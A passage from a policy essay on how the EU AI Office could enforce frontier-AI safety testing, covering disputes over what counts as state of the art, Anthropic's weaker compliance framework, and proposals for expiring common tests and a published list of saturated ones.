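A rule that avoids going out of date by naming no method can be very hard to enforce. The Basel Committee's count of trading losses was crude, but a bank with ten exceptions couldn't dispute that it was in the red zone. If the AI Office says that a company's tests are no longer state of the art, the company can dispute what counts as state of the art, the evidence that its tests fall short, and whether the alternative is better.

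METR's November assessment suggests how difficult such a case could be. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. If experts with inside access can't agree on what the evidence means, the AI Office would struggle to prove that a company interpreted it wrongly.

Flexibility also gives companies room to promise less. Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies for an advocacy group, criticised Anthropic for adopting, alongside its main policy, a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei may be right that a fixed commitment would have become impractical, but outsiders can't easily tell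 whether that was the reason or whether Anthropic wanted to avoid the commitment.

The AI Office could name some methods without fixing them permanently. It might require every company to run a small set of common tests, each with an expiry date and a score above which the test stops counting as evidence that a model is safe. If that score were set at solving 50% of the hardest tasks, a company whose model solved 60% would have to use a harder test or treat the model as having reached the tier. Companies could also run better tests, and officials could use the common results to compare companies.

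The AI Office could also publish a list of tests that no longer provide reassurance. Officials would need much less evidence to show that a test has stopped working than to choose the best replacement, and the list would rarely need correcting, because a test that the strongest models have saturated doesn't become difficult again. A company that relied on a listed test would have to explain what other evidence it had. The AI Office could start with the scores it already receives in Model Reports, without waiting for the next review of the Code.
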